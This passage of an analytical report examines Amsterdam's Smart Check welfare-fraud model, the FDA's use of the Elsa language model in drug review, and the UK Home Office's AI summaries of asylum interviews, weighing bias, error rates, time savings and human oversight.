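The live pilot took place between April and August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Caseworkers had previously flagged about 7 per cent of people, equivalent to roughly 110 in a group of that size. The city hoped the model would flag fewer, but it flagged more. According to Lighthouse Reports, its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

The bias also changed direction:

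| | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| Original model in tests | Non-Dutch and non-Western nationals, men |
| Reweighted model in tests | Little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch nationals, women (22 per cent more often than men) |

The city's own account is more favourable. A project page on openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because published accounts disagree about how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which would have left nothing to compare it with.

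The threshold explains some of the extra flags. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, far more than among ordinary applicants. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call such a mismatch between training data and real use a distribution shift, and warn that it can make a model look much better than it is. If the rate was 50 per cent in training and 7 per cent among real applicants, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean a real probability of only about 9 per cent. By the 1/(1 + *k*) rule from the emergency-grant example, investigating at 9 per cent implies that a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The city had said it wanted fewer needless investigations, so that weighting would have been close to the opposite of its policy.

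Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, the women's figure would be 22 per cent higher, but a gap of that size would appear nearly one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. The city's verdict of "inconclusive" is therefore statistically reasonable, but it was not enough for a project promoted mainly for its fairness.

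Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another year, but De Zwart advised the city to stop. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. He later told the city council that he would have found a biased pilot "very difficult to justify". The council backed him in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

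Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. He has a point, since the city held the model to a standard that its staff had failed to meet. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times.

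### The objection to predicting suspicion

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. After three meetings with city staff, it wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It objected to using age as a risk factor, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

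The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. The disagreement was over whether to score applicants at all, but the city had treated it as one about which inputs to use. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. Elected city councillors had even less say, and learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it.

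A perfect model would end the dispute over fairness measures but would not answer this objection. If 3 per cent of 1,600 applications were fraudulent, it would flag those 48 and nobody else. Every group would have a false positive rate of zero, so the measures would no longer conflict, but the city would still have scored 1,552 honest people for suspicion.

Defenders of Smart Check can argue that caseworkers already read every application with suspicion. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed and said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory. But a caseworker can point to something wrong in an application, such as a missing bank statement, whereas the model bases its score on how other people's cases turned out. De Zwart questioned whether a city may judge its citizens this way. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients, feared that officials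 would hide behind "digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

Accuracy still matters somewhat to the objection, because an intrusion is easier to defend if it achieves something. De Zwart advised stopping because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. A court had weighed similar considerations in 2020, when it ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts, the court held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy.

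Amnesty International says public bodies should not use AI for such decisions at all, while Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews these systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Extra safeguards may not persuade the people affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

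De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such an algorithm would also make predictions from personal data, so some of the privacy objections would remain. But a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit, and a false negative would leave someone without money they were owed. Bell and colleagues note that when a system offers help, differences in false negative rates can be used to measure discrimination, so the city would have needed a different test of fairness.

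## Language models in US drug review

Smart Check gave each applicant a score, so reporters could count its errors and compare them across groups. Elsa, the language model the FDA provides to its staff, produces text instead. A reviewer might use it to summarise a trial report before judging whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

### From application to approval letter

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial results, manufacturing details and a proposed label. Some applications are more than 500,000 pages long, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*. FDA staff check that the application is complete enough to review, then divide up the work. A doctor assesses benefits and harms, a statistician reruns the main analyses, and other specialists examine the animal studies, the dose and the manufacturing. Inspectors may visit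 factories and trial sites.

The reviewers send questions to the company, sometimes consult outside advisers, and write up their conclusions. They also negotiate the label, which tells doctors who should take the drug and what its risks are. A senior official then signs either an approval letter or a "complete response letter", which explains why the FDA can't approve the drug as it stands. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review.

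Elsa can help at several stages:

| Stage | What FDA staff do | What Elsa can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trial | Review the company's protocol | Summarise the protocol |
| Reading the evidence | Judge how well the drug works and what harm it does | Summarise side-effect reports, search files, draw charts |
| Agreeing the label | Compare the wording with other labels | List the differences |
| Writing to the company | Ask questions and point out problems | Draft the letter |
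| Writing the review | Explain the conclusions | Draft passages |

Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that Elsa displays an on-screen notice to staff that human experts must make all regulatory decisions.

### Elsa's first eighteen months

In May 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced the agency's first AI-assisted scientific review. *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (McKay, 2025) quotes an official in the drug centre who said review tasks that used to take three days could now take him minutes. Makary launched an AI tool called Elsa for all staff on 2 June, four weeks ahead of his own deadline. Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude model and could not search the agency's files, so staff had to upload the documents they wanted it to read.

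In December 2025 the FDA gave staff the option of using "agentic" tools, which can carry out a series of steps, and named pre-market reviews and "review validation" among the possible uses. In May 2026 it released Elsa 4.0 and merged more than 40 data systems into a platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). It began connecting Elsa to HALO so that staff could query the agency's records without uploading anything. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA had by then replaced Claude with Google's Gemini.

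Makary resigned that same month, and Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, had also left by July. That July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the acting commissioner still called AI a top priority. In September, the FDA appointed Jared Seehafer as its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*).

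The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee in November, and Sara Brenner became the latest acting head at the start of December, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. The FDA now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because the president ordered federal agencies to change the term. The FDA (2026) says on its SI web page that it uses such tools to help its employees.

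### Invented studies

In July 2025 CNN interviewed six current and former FDA employees about Elsa. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that some found it helpful for meeting notes and summaries, but three said it cited studies that did not exist. It also gave wrong answers to simple questions, such as how many drugs in a certain class the FDA had approved for children. One employee said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Futurism reports that another said staying alert for errors wasted a lot of time.

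NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* describes a reviewer's account of a similar problem with official guidance. Elsa produced a quotation so believable that colleagues searched the FDA's network for the guidance document, which did not exist. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft letters that cited guidance.

The FDA replied that CNN had taken its information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. When Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate, the FDA's spokesman did not answer. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, told NOTUS that all language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had added safeguards, disclaimers and training.

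Some of the disagreement probably comes from people using Elsa in different ways. One reviewer told Al-Faruque that they had uploaded test reports, asked questions about them and checked the answers, finding only two minor mistakes. In RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*, Walsh said that Elsa could not invent things when it had to cite documents from a library, but that without one it could hallucinate like any other model. His first claim is too strong, because a model can cite a real document and still misreport it, although the citation gives the reviewer something to check.

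All these accounts date from Elsa's first two months. The FDA has since changed the underlying model and released several new versions, so the accounts are poor evidence of how often Elsa makes mistakes now.

### What the FDA has measured

The FDA has published more about how many people use Elsa than about how accurate it is. Walsh reported about 6,000 weekly users in June 2025, and by December more than 70 per cent of staff had used it. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that over 90 per cent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Since use is voluntary, these figures suggest that many staff find the tools helpful, though they may not notice what the tools leave out.

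The accuracy figures that officials give are for redaction rather than drug review. According to Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), officials said at a conference in May 2026 that AI was 98 per cent accurate at redacting confidential information from records the FDA releases to the public. HHS has a separate redaction pilot, and its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* gives an error rate below 5 per cent. In one test the system made 148,813 redactions, and staff found no missed names, addresses or identifying numbers in the pages they checked. HHS gives no matching figure for false positives, where the system redacted text unnecessarily.

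For scientific work, the FDA has an internal system called REN Bench, which checks language models' output against the agency's own data. The FDA does not seem to have published the results, or any study of how often Elsa's summaries omit something important or whether reviewers reach different conclusions when they use Elsa. The UK Home Office, by contrast, has published tests of its asylum summaries.

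Federal rules require testing before use, monitoring and an impact assessment for AI that an agency classes as "high-impact". HHS put only two of its nearly 450 AI uses in that category, neither of them at the FDA, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The category covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The FDA could argue that Elsa falls outside it because reviewers make the decisions. That is reasonable if they also read the studies, but if a reviewer reads only Elsa's summary of a study, the summary is the main basis for the reviewer's conclusions about it.

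### Speed and other kinds of success

When the FDA launched Elsa, it said the tool would help employees "work more efficiently" and that the project was ahead of schedule and under budget. Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, wanted AI to make a "first-pass" through applications and hoped to give some companies a decision within weeks. Edwards (2025) quotes them promising faster cures, especially for people with neglected and rare diseases.

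If a new drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, approving it two months earlier would save 200 lives. But suppose a faster review might also miss a side effect that would kill 2,000 people before the FDA withdrew the drug. The faster review would then save lives on balance only if it raised the chance of that mistake by less than 10 percentage points (200/2,000). FDA officials often talk about the time saved, but they have published almost nothing for estimating the added risk.

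It is also hard to tell how much time Elsa saves overall. Officials said in May 2026 that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information. If Elsa made this five times as fast, total working time would fall by about 40 per cent, less the time staff spent checking the output. A decision might still have to wait for a factory inspection or for the company to answer a question.

Patients want different things from a faster review. In the heart-failure survey described earlier, some would accept much more uncertainty than others to get a device that might help them. Someone with no other treatment may care most about an early decision, while someone whose current drug works well has more reason to want a thorough search for side effects.

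PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, told NOTUS that reviews should be timely and that AI needs human oversight. Michael Hinckle, a lawyer who represents companies, told McKay that a client could spend a lot of time and money responding to a problem that the software had made up. Another lawyer, Susan Lee, asked whether AI might treat similar applicants differently.

Companies also want the FDA to keep their data from helping their rivals. Turow points out that the FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's, and she worries that HALO could weaken this separation. The FDA says that Elsa does not train on companies' data, but a model can search files without training on them. If a search turned up liver damage in trials of another company's similar drug, a patient would want the reviewer to know, but that company would consider this a breach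 of confidentiality. Whoever sets HALO's access controls therefore has to choose between these goals as well as keep the data secure.

Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under Presidents Obama and Biden, is enthusiastic about using AI for tedious work, but he told NOTUS that somebody must evaluate it throughout and keep political favouritism out of it. Gail Javitt, a lawyer at a firm specialising in FDA matters, warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer too much. The FDA reviewers' union told McKay that members did not know whether Elsa would replace them, whether they would have to use it, or what would keep it free of bias.

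### Two accurate summaries

A summary can influence a reviewer without containing a single error. Here are invented results for a migraine drug, from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Average attacks a month | 4 | 5 |
| Patients with a serious side effect | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, patients with liver injury | 4 | 0 |

One summary might read: "The drug reduced attacks by 20 per cent, and serious side effects were equally common in both groups." Another might read: "Four of the 1,000 patients taking the drug suffered liver injury, compared with none on placebo. The drug prevented one attack a month." Both are accurate, but a reviewer who reads only the first will give liver injury no weight. If a million people took the drug, that rate would mean 4,000 injuries.

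The liver cases could be a coincidence. If the drug did not affect the liver, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance (1 in 16) that all four cases fell in the drug group. A summary that mentioned only differences passing the usual 2.5 per cent test would leave them out, although safety reviewers look for small clusters like this. An instruction such as "list the main safety findings" does not set a threshold, so the model applies its own, and the reviewer may never learn what it was.

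Elsa could also give a finding too much weight because many papers support it. Steven Musser, who oversees the FDA's research on food, warned at the May 2026 conference that AI might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for the quality of the studies. The three could be large, careful trials, while the 100 could be small ones with the same flaw. Elsa's answers can change from one query to the next, so two reviewers with the same file may start from different summaries.

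The FDA already takes misleading omissions by companies seriously. In *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026), an official cites a 2015 internal analysis of companies' public statements after the agency refused to approve their products. The companies left out 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. The official warns that such omissions can mislead patients and investors, which can happen even if every sentence in an announcement is true.

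A defender of Elsa could reply that reviewers have always worked with summaries. Each application includes summaries by the company, which has an interest in making the drug look good. A summary by the FDA's model may well be more balanced. But Turow advises companies to run their applications through AI before filing so they can deal with problems a model might flag. That could make applications clearer. A company could also keep rewording an awkward finding until it no longer appeared in the model's summary.

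### Checking with fewer staff

The FDA says that its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation". A reviewer can easily check a figure by opening the cited page, but the only sure way to find out what a summary has left out is to read the original, which uses up most of the time saved.

The FDA has also lost many of the people who would check Elsa's summaries. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began to rehire some of them in May. The agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). A manager with too few reviewers will be tempted to use any time Elsa saves to get through more applications instead of checking its work. Athni also worries that reviewers who rely on AI will lose some of their skill at judging the original evidence, which would make them worse at spotting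 the AI's mistakes.

The shortage is also an argument for using Elsa, since an overworked reviewer will not read 500,000 pages closely anyway. Elsa 4.0 can turn scanned documents into searchable text, and it may find a warning in an old file that nobody would otherwise open. A fair test would compare what reviewers catch with Elsa to what the same number of reviewers catch without it. The FDA could do this by giving both groups old applications with known problems.

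Walsh responded to worries about errors by saying that several people look at everything the FDA sends out. This helps most when they read the evidence separately. Suppose three people read a full study and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a warning sign. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If all three instead read the same summary, and it omits the sign, they will all miss it unless somebody opens the study. The same problem could arise if the FDA used an AI agent to "validate" a review that relied on Elsa, because two systems built on the same model may overlook the same things.

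### What the public record shows

The FDA publishes its approval letters and, for many drugs, the reviews behind them. None of these documents appears to state whether a reviewer used Elsa, which version the reviewer used or what it did. Lawyers for drug companies told McKay they wondered whether they would know if AI had influenced a decision.

The FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but officials at the May 2026 conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising.

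In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that a company using AI in a submission should assess the risks and explain how it developed the model. The FDA could publish similar details about Elsa with each review. Sridhar Mantha, then the agency's acting chief information officer, said in May 2026 that its tools could trace the sources of the information in an answer. If the FDA keeps records of those sources, it could list the documents that Elsa retrieved for a reviewer, although the list would not show which ones the reviewer read.

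## Language models in UK asylum decisions

Asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, now have two tools built on a language model. One summarises applicants' interviews, and the other searches official information about the countries they fled. The Home Office has no way to learn from its asylum decisions comparable to that for drug approvals, where doctors may notice that a drug harms people and the FDA can withdraw it. It does not routinely check what happens to the people it sends home, and when it lets someone stay, nobody can discover what would have happened if they had been sent back.

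### What the caseworker has to decide

Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion for the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, describes the two-stage test Parliament set in 2022. The caseworker first decides whether it is more likely than not that the applicant has the characteristic they claim, such as being gay, and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" of persecution if the applicant returns. Human rights law also forbids the UK to send anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment.

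A reasonable likelihood or a real risk can be well below 50 per cent. UK law gives no figure, but in 1987 the US Supreme Court suggested that a one in ten chance could be enough for a well-founded fear. By the 1/(1 + *k*) rule from the emergency-grant example, a 10 per cent threshold implies that a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, while the 50 per cent threshold at the first stage implies that they are equally bad.

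Using both thresholds can produce odd results. Here are two invented applicants, each of whom would be in danger only if her account of herself is true:

| | Chance that her account is true | Risk on return if it is true | Overall risk | Refugee status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 45% | 80% | 36% | No, fails the first stage |
| Applicant B | 60% | 20% | 12% | Yes |

A is in three times as much danger as B, but only B qualifies as a refugee. A could still argue that human rights law prevents her removal. Before the 2022 change, caseworkers applied the lower standard at both stages, so A would probably have qualified too. A supporter of the change can say that the state should not give refugee status to someone whose story is probably false. Someone who cares mainly about danger will think the old rule was better.

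Many applicants have few documents, so their claims depend heavily on whether the caseworker believes them. Caseworkers check whether an applicant's account is detailed and consistent, and compare it with information about the country of origin. In a judgment quoted in the legal opinion, Lord Justice Sedley said that everything capable of having a bearing on a claim must get "the weight, great or little, due to it".

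A small error in an interview summary can make an asylum seeker's account look inconsistent. Suppose an Iranian man says in his interview that the police arrested him around the Iranian new year, "in March, or maybe early April", and the summary gives the date as April. If he later produces a court paper dated 22 March, a caseworker who relies on the summary may see a contradiction and start to doubt the rest of his account.

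A wrongful refusal (a false negative) can lead to prison, torture or death. A wrongful grant (a false positive) lets someone with no right to protection stay, which costs public money and may encourage weak claims. Most people probably think the first error is worse, but a refugee lawyer and a voter who fears that the system is losing public support may disagree about how much worse.

### Competing aims

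Asylum officials have to protect refugees. Ministers also want them to refuse people who have no right to stay. Both applicants and ministers want quick decisions, since applicants can wait months for an answer and the government pays for many of them to live in hotels. Officials are also supposed to treat similar cases alike.

Tuckett (2026), the official inspector of the borders and immigration system, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* that senior staff named two main objectives: ending the use of hotels and reducing the number of asylum seekers on government support. He found no stated overall aim for asylum decisions. Staff had cut the number of cases waiting for a first decision from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, but Tuckett thought quality had suffered as a result. In his office's survey, 84 per cent of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised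 the quantity of their output.

Consistency can conflict with accuracy too. The Home Office set a standard interview length of two hours, though it allowed extensions. More than 80 per cent of surveyed caseworkers thought two hours was too short, and inspectors found that some caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers. A standard length treats everyone alike in one sense but is harder on applicants with complicated stories. Practice also varied between offices. Some banned follow-up interviews, and one regularly used a streamlined process for granting asylum that another never used.

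### How good the human decisions are

The Home Office records its internal quality checks in a system called Calibre, which scores decisions from 1 to 5. Tuckett published the results for adult cases in the year to October 2025:

| Score | What it means | Share of decisions checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 20 per cent minor errors | 39% |
| 2 | 20 per cent or more minor errors | 15% |
| 3 | At least one significant error | 23% |
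| 4 | At least one "fail" error, but the outcome is probably correct | 18% |
| 5 | At least one "fail" error, and the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 6% |

The target was for 75 per cent of decisions to score 1 or 2. The inspectors calculated that 54 per cent did. The Home Office's figure for the same period was 62 per cent, and nobody could explain the difference. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a guide to the UK asylum system, cites a similar National Audit Office finding of significant or fail errors in 42 per cent of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025.

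Officials also make errors, both when they grant asylum and when they refuse it. When a Home Office team looked at 47 grants of asylum in 2025, it found that 37 contained too little evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. Another unit reviews some refusals before they reach a tribunal. A wrong or partly flawed decision was the reason for 74 per cent of its withdrawals in 2024. Neither figure is a general error rate, since the first sample was small and the second covers only withdrawn refusals.

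A Calibre score of 4 means that a second official thinks the first one probably reached the right answer, which doesn't establish whether the applicant was really in danger. The checking is also uneven. When senior caseworkers reviewed the work of the specialists responsible for quality, they found only 38 per cent of it satisfactory for decisions. Tribunals provide another opinion, but because of a change of computer system, the Home Office could not give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes.

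The Home Office also told inspectors that it planned to describe decisions scoring 3 or 4 as "correct decisions with errors". On the inspectors' figures, the share of decisions publicly reported as correct would then be about 94 per cent, even if decision-making did not improve.

### The two tools

Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's main interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The caseworker deciding the case may not have conducted the interview, or may have forgotten much of it by then. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that summarises the relevant official notes when a caseworker asks a question, such as how opposition activists are treated in a country.

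The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a "Large Language Model". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies the model as GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the Home Office accesses through Microsoft. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) names Methods Analytics as a partner in developing the tools. The Home Office has not published the prompt, which contains the instructions for what the model should put in a summary.

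### The 2024 pilots

The main evidence on the tools comes from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which compared caseworkers who had each tool with others who did not:

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
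| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when caseworkers wrote their decisions. All these times come from the caseworkers' own logs. The Home Office chose offices based on availability, so they may not have been typical. It said it would need a larger sample to judge whether either tool was worth the money.

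Specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a full human check, and its results do not show what would happen if caseworkers also received the faulty summaries.

Even after this check, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The figure seems to come from a survey that 26 caseworkers answered, which would make it six people. Of the same respondents, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65 per cent would continue using the tool, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. Some complained that the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers had left them out to keep the pilot technically simple.

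Opinions of policy search were also mixed. Of 39 respondents, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the official notes accurately and 5 per cent were not. Just over half wanted to keep using it. The Home Office measured respondents' confidence in this tool but did not report an error rate for its answers.

To test the tools' effect on decisions, staff used Calibre to check a sample from each group. Similar shares of decisions passed with and without the tools, and no reviewer attributed a failed decision to the summaries. The Home Office concluded that the summaries did not affect decision quality, but the samples were too small to support that conclusion. Even if staff had checked all 429 cases in the summary pilot, and about half the decisions in each group had met the standard, chance could easily have produced a gap of up to 11 percentage points. A real fall in quality of five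 or even ten points might have gone unnoticed.

The pilots also had too few cases to test fully whether the tools affected some groups of applicants more than others. None of the caseworkers interviewed about the summaries felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, because caseworkers who didn't know that a summary had left out a fact would also say they weren't influenced.

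### The 2026 rollout

All asylum caseworkers got access to the policy search tool in July 2025. The Home Office had planned to release the summary tool by January 2026, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, but it went live in late April.

Later figures come from replies to freedom of information requests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists checked 203 summaries after the rollout, passing 139 and failing 45 (22 per cent). The published accounts do not explain what happened to the other 19. Failed or flagged summaries go to a second review, and specialists failed 30 of the 56 they reviewed again.

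*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an account of the group's full report by the immigration law network EIN, gives failure rates of 22 per cent at the first review and 15 per cent (30 of the original 203) at the second. The Open Rights Group notes that both exceed the pilot's 9 per cent. The comparison is suggestive, but the specialists may have used a different standard in the pilot than in the later reviews. In the pilot, they could reject a summary because information was missing. The form they use now has five criteria, and Illingworth quotes the Home Office as saying that a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency with the facts.

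Each summary gets a score for relevance, which covers whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score cannot fail a summary by itself. If an applicant fears persecution both for her politics and for leaving her religion, a summary that covers only her politics could be accurate and give the caseworker a good idea of most of the case. A strict specialist might fail it as not useful, but a more lenient one could pass it with a low relevance score.

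Campaigners have emphasised how few summaries were checked, putting the share at 0.3 per cent. They divided the 203 summaries checked by an estimated 70,000 cases handled over four months. The Home Office has not said how many summaries it produced, and there could be far fewer summaries than cases.

Checking a small share of the summaries can still show roughly how often the tool fails. If specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate at first review is probably within six points of 22 per cent, whether there were 10,000 summaries or 70,000. But checking so few does almost nothing for most applicants, whose summaries go unchecked. During the pilot, specialists removed the bad summaries they found before anyone used them. If the 15 per cent rate is typical, a caseworker would now receive a faulty summary in about one case in seven.

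Caseworkers can report problems to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. They may not notice most errors, especially if they trust the summary or have no page references to check. A newer model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but summarising would still require choosing what to leave out.

The Home Office has even less current information about policy search. In April 2026 the minister then responsible told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped, according to EIN. An answer that was accurate in the pilot may be dangerously out of date after a coup in the country it describes.

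In 2025 the inspector's survey asked caseworkers whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant. Of the 138 who gave an opinion, 72 agreed, 21 disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question covered any AI tool, and 38 caseworkers had used tools other than the two approved ones. Inspectors found that some staff had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters. This gives the Home Office an argument for providing its own tools, since overworked staff may otherwise use worse ones.

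### Where the 23 minutes come from

Ministers cite the 23 minutes as a benefit of the summaries, but in April Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP who chairs a cross-party group on refugees, told Computing that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents", which is consistent with the Home Office's stated policy.

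The pilot measured the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, implies that caseworkers without the tool spent about 72 minutes on a transcript and those with it about 49. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

Caseworkers could save time by using a summary and still read every page of a transcript once. A caseworker might read the transcript when preparing a case, then reread much of it three weeks later before writing the decision. A summary could replace some of that rereading. The Home Office says it designed the tool partly to help people get back into a case, and some users described it as a refresher. The averages can't show how often summaries replaced rereading and how often caseworkers skipped pages.

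The rule is also hard to enforce. Norris said that quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but a checker who reads a decision letter may be unable to tell whether a fact in it came from the transcript or the summary. A more informative test would be to give caseworkers mock cases in which the summary omits a decisive fact from the transcript, and count how many find it.

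If the saving is real, the Home Office could use the time for longer interviews, which most caseworkers in the survey wanted, or for more cases per caseworker. The second seems more likely, because managers had already raised productivity targets in July 2025. The two uses would serve different aims, but the evaluation would report the same 23-minute saving for both.

The asylum system as a whole does not seem to have become faster so far. According to the Open Rights Group's analysis of Home Office data, reported by EIN, caseworkers made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month in the months after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29 per cent. The tools did not necessarily cause these changes. Staff numbers, priorities and the mix of cases can also change from year to year, and the tools might have saved time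 that the Home Office lost elsewhere.

### The legal challenge and the Home Office's reply

The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the March 2026 legal opinion, according to EIN. They think applicants have a right to receive the summary and to know that officials are using AI on their claims and how they are using it. In their view, failing to tell applicants is likely to be unlawful. They argue that a decision could be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that left out relevant evidence, and that the Home Office has a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and any bias. They also raise data protection and equality law.

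These are the views of lawyers writing for a campaigning client, based on public information, and no court seems to have ruled on the tools. Their argument about disclosure is still serious. Applicants can get the transcript and recording of their interview and correct mistakes, but they never see the summary. A caseworker who writes notes has read or heard the interview, whereas one who receives a summary may not have. This weakens a reply the Home Office might make, that applicants don't see a caseworker's handwritten notes either.

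The barristers also propose a different success criterion, which is how well the tools identify the relevant facts. They accept efficiency as an aim as long as caseworkers still consider all of those facts. By this criterion, relevance would be the most important item on the marking form. Specialists could list the important facts in a few hundred transcripts and count how many appear in the summaries. They would sometimes disagree about which facts were important, but the count would show more about protection than the number of minutes saved.

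Home Office ministers reply that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read the evidence. This partly answers the barristers' complaint that they could find no clear instruction to read it. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, respond that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI's text against the original. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker may read the summary and the transcript without comparing them, and carry over a wrong date from the summary.

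The Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, a set of principles for departments, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but both tools went into general use afterwards. The Home Office has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are still at an early stage, and says it will add them to the public register of government algorithms retrospectively.

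Outsiders have had limited success in getting more information. In June 2026 the ICO, the information regulator, allowed the Home Office to withhold material about the evaluation of the pilots (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The regulator accepted that the request concerned the formulation of government policy and information given in confidence. By then, caseworkers across the country were already using both tools.

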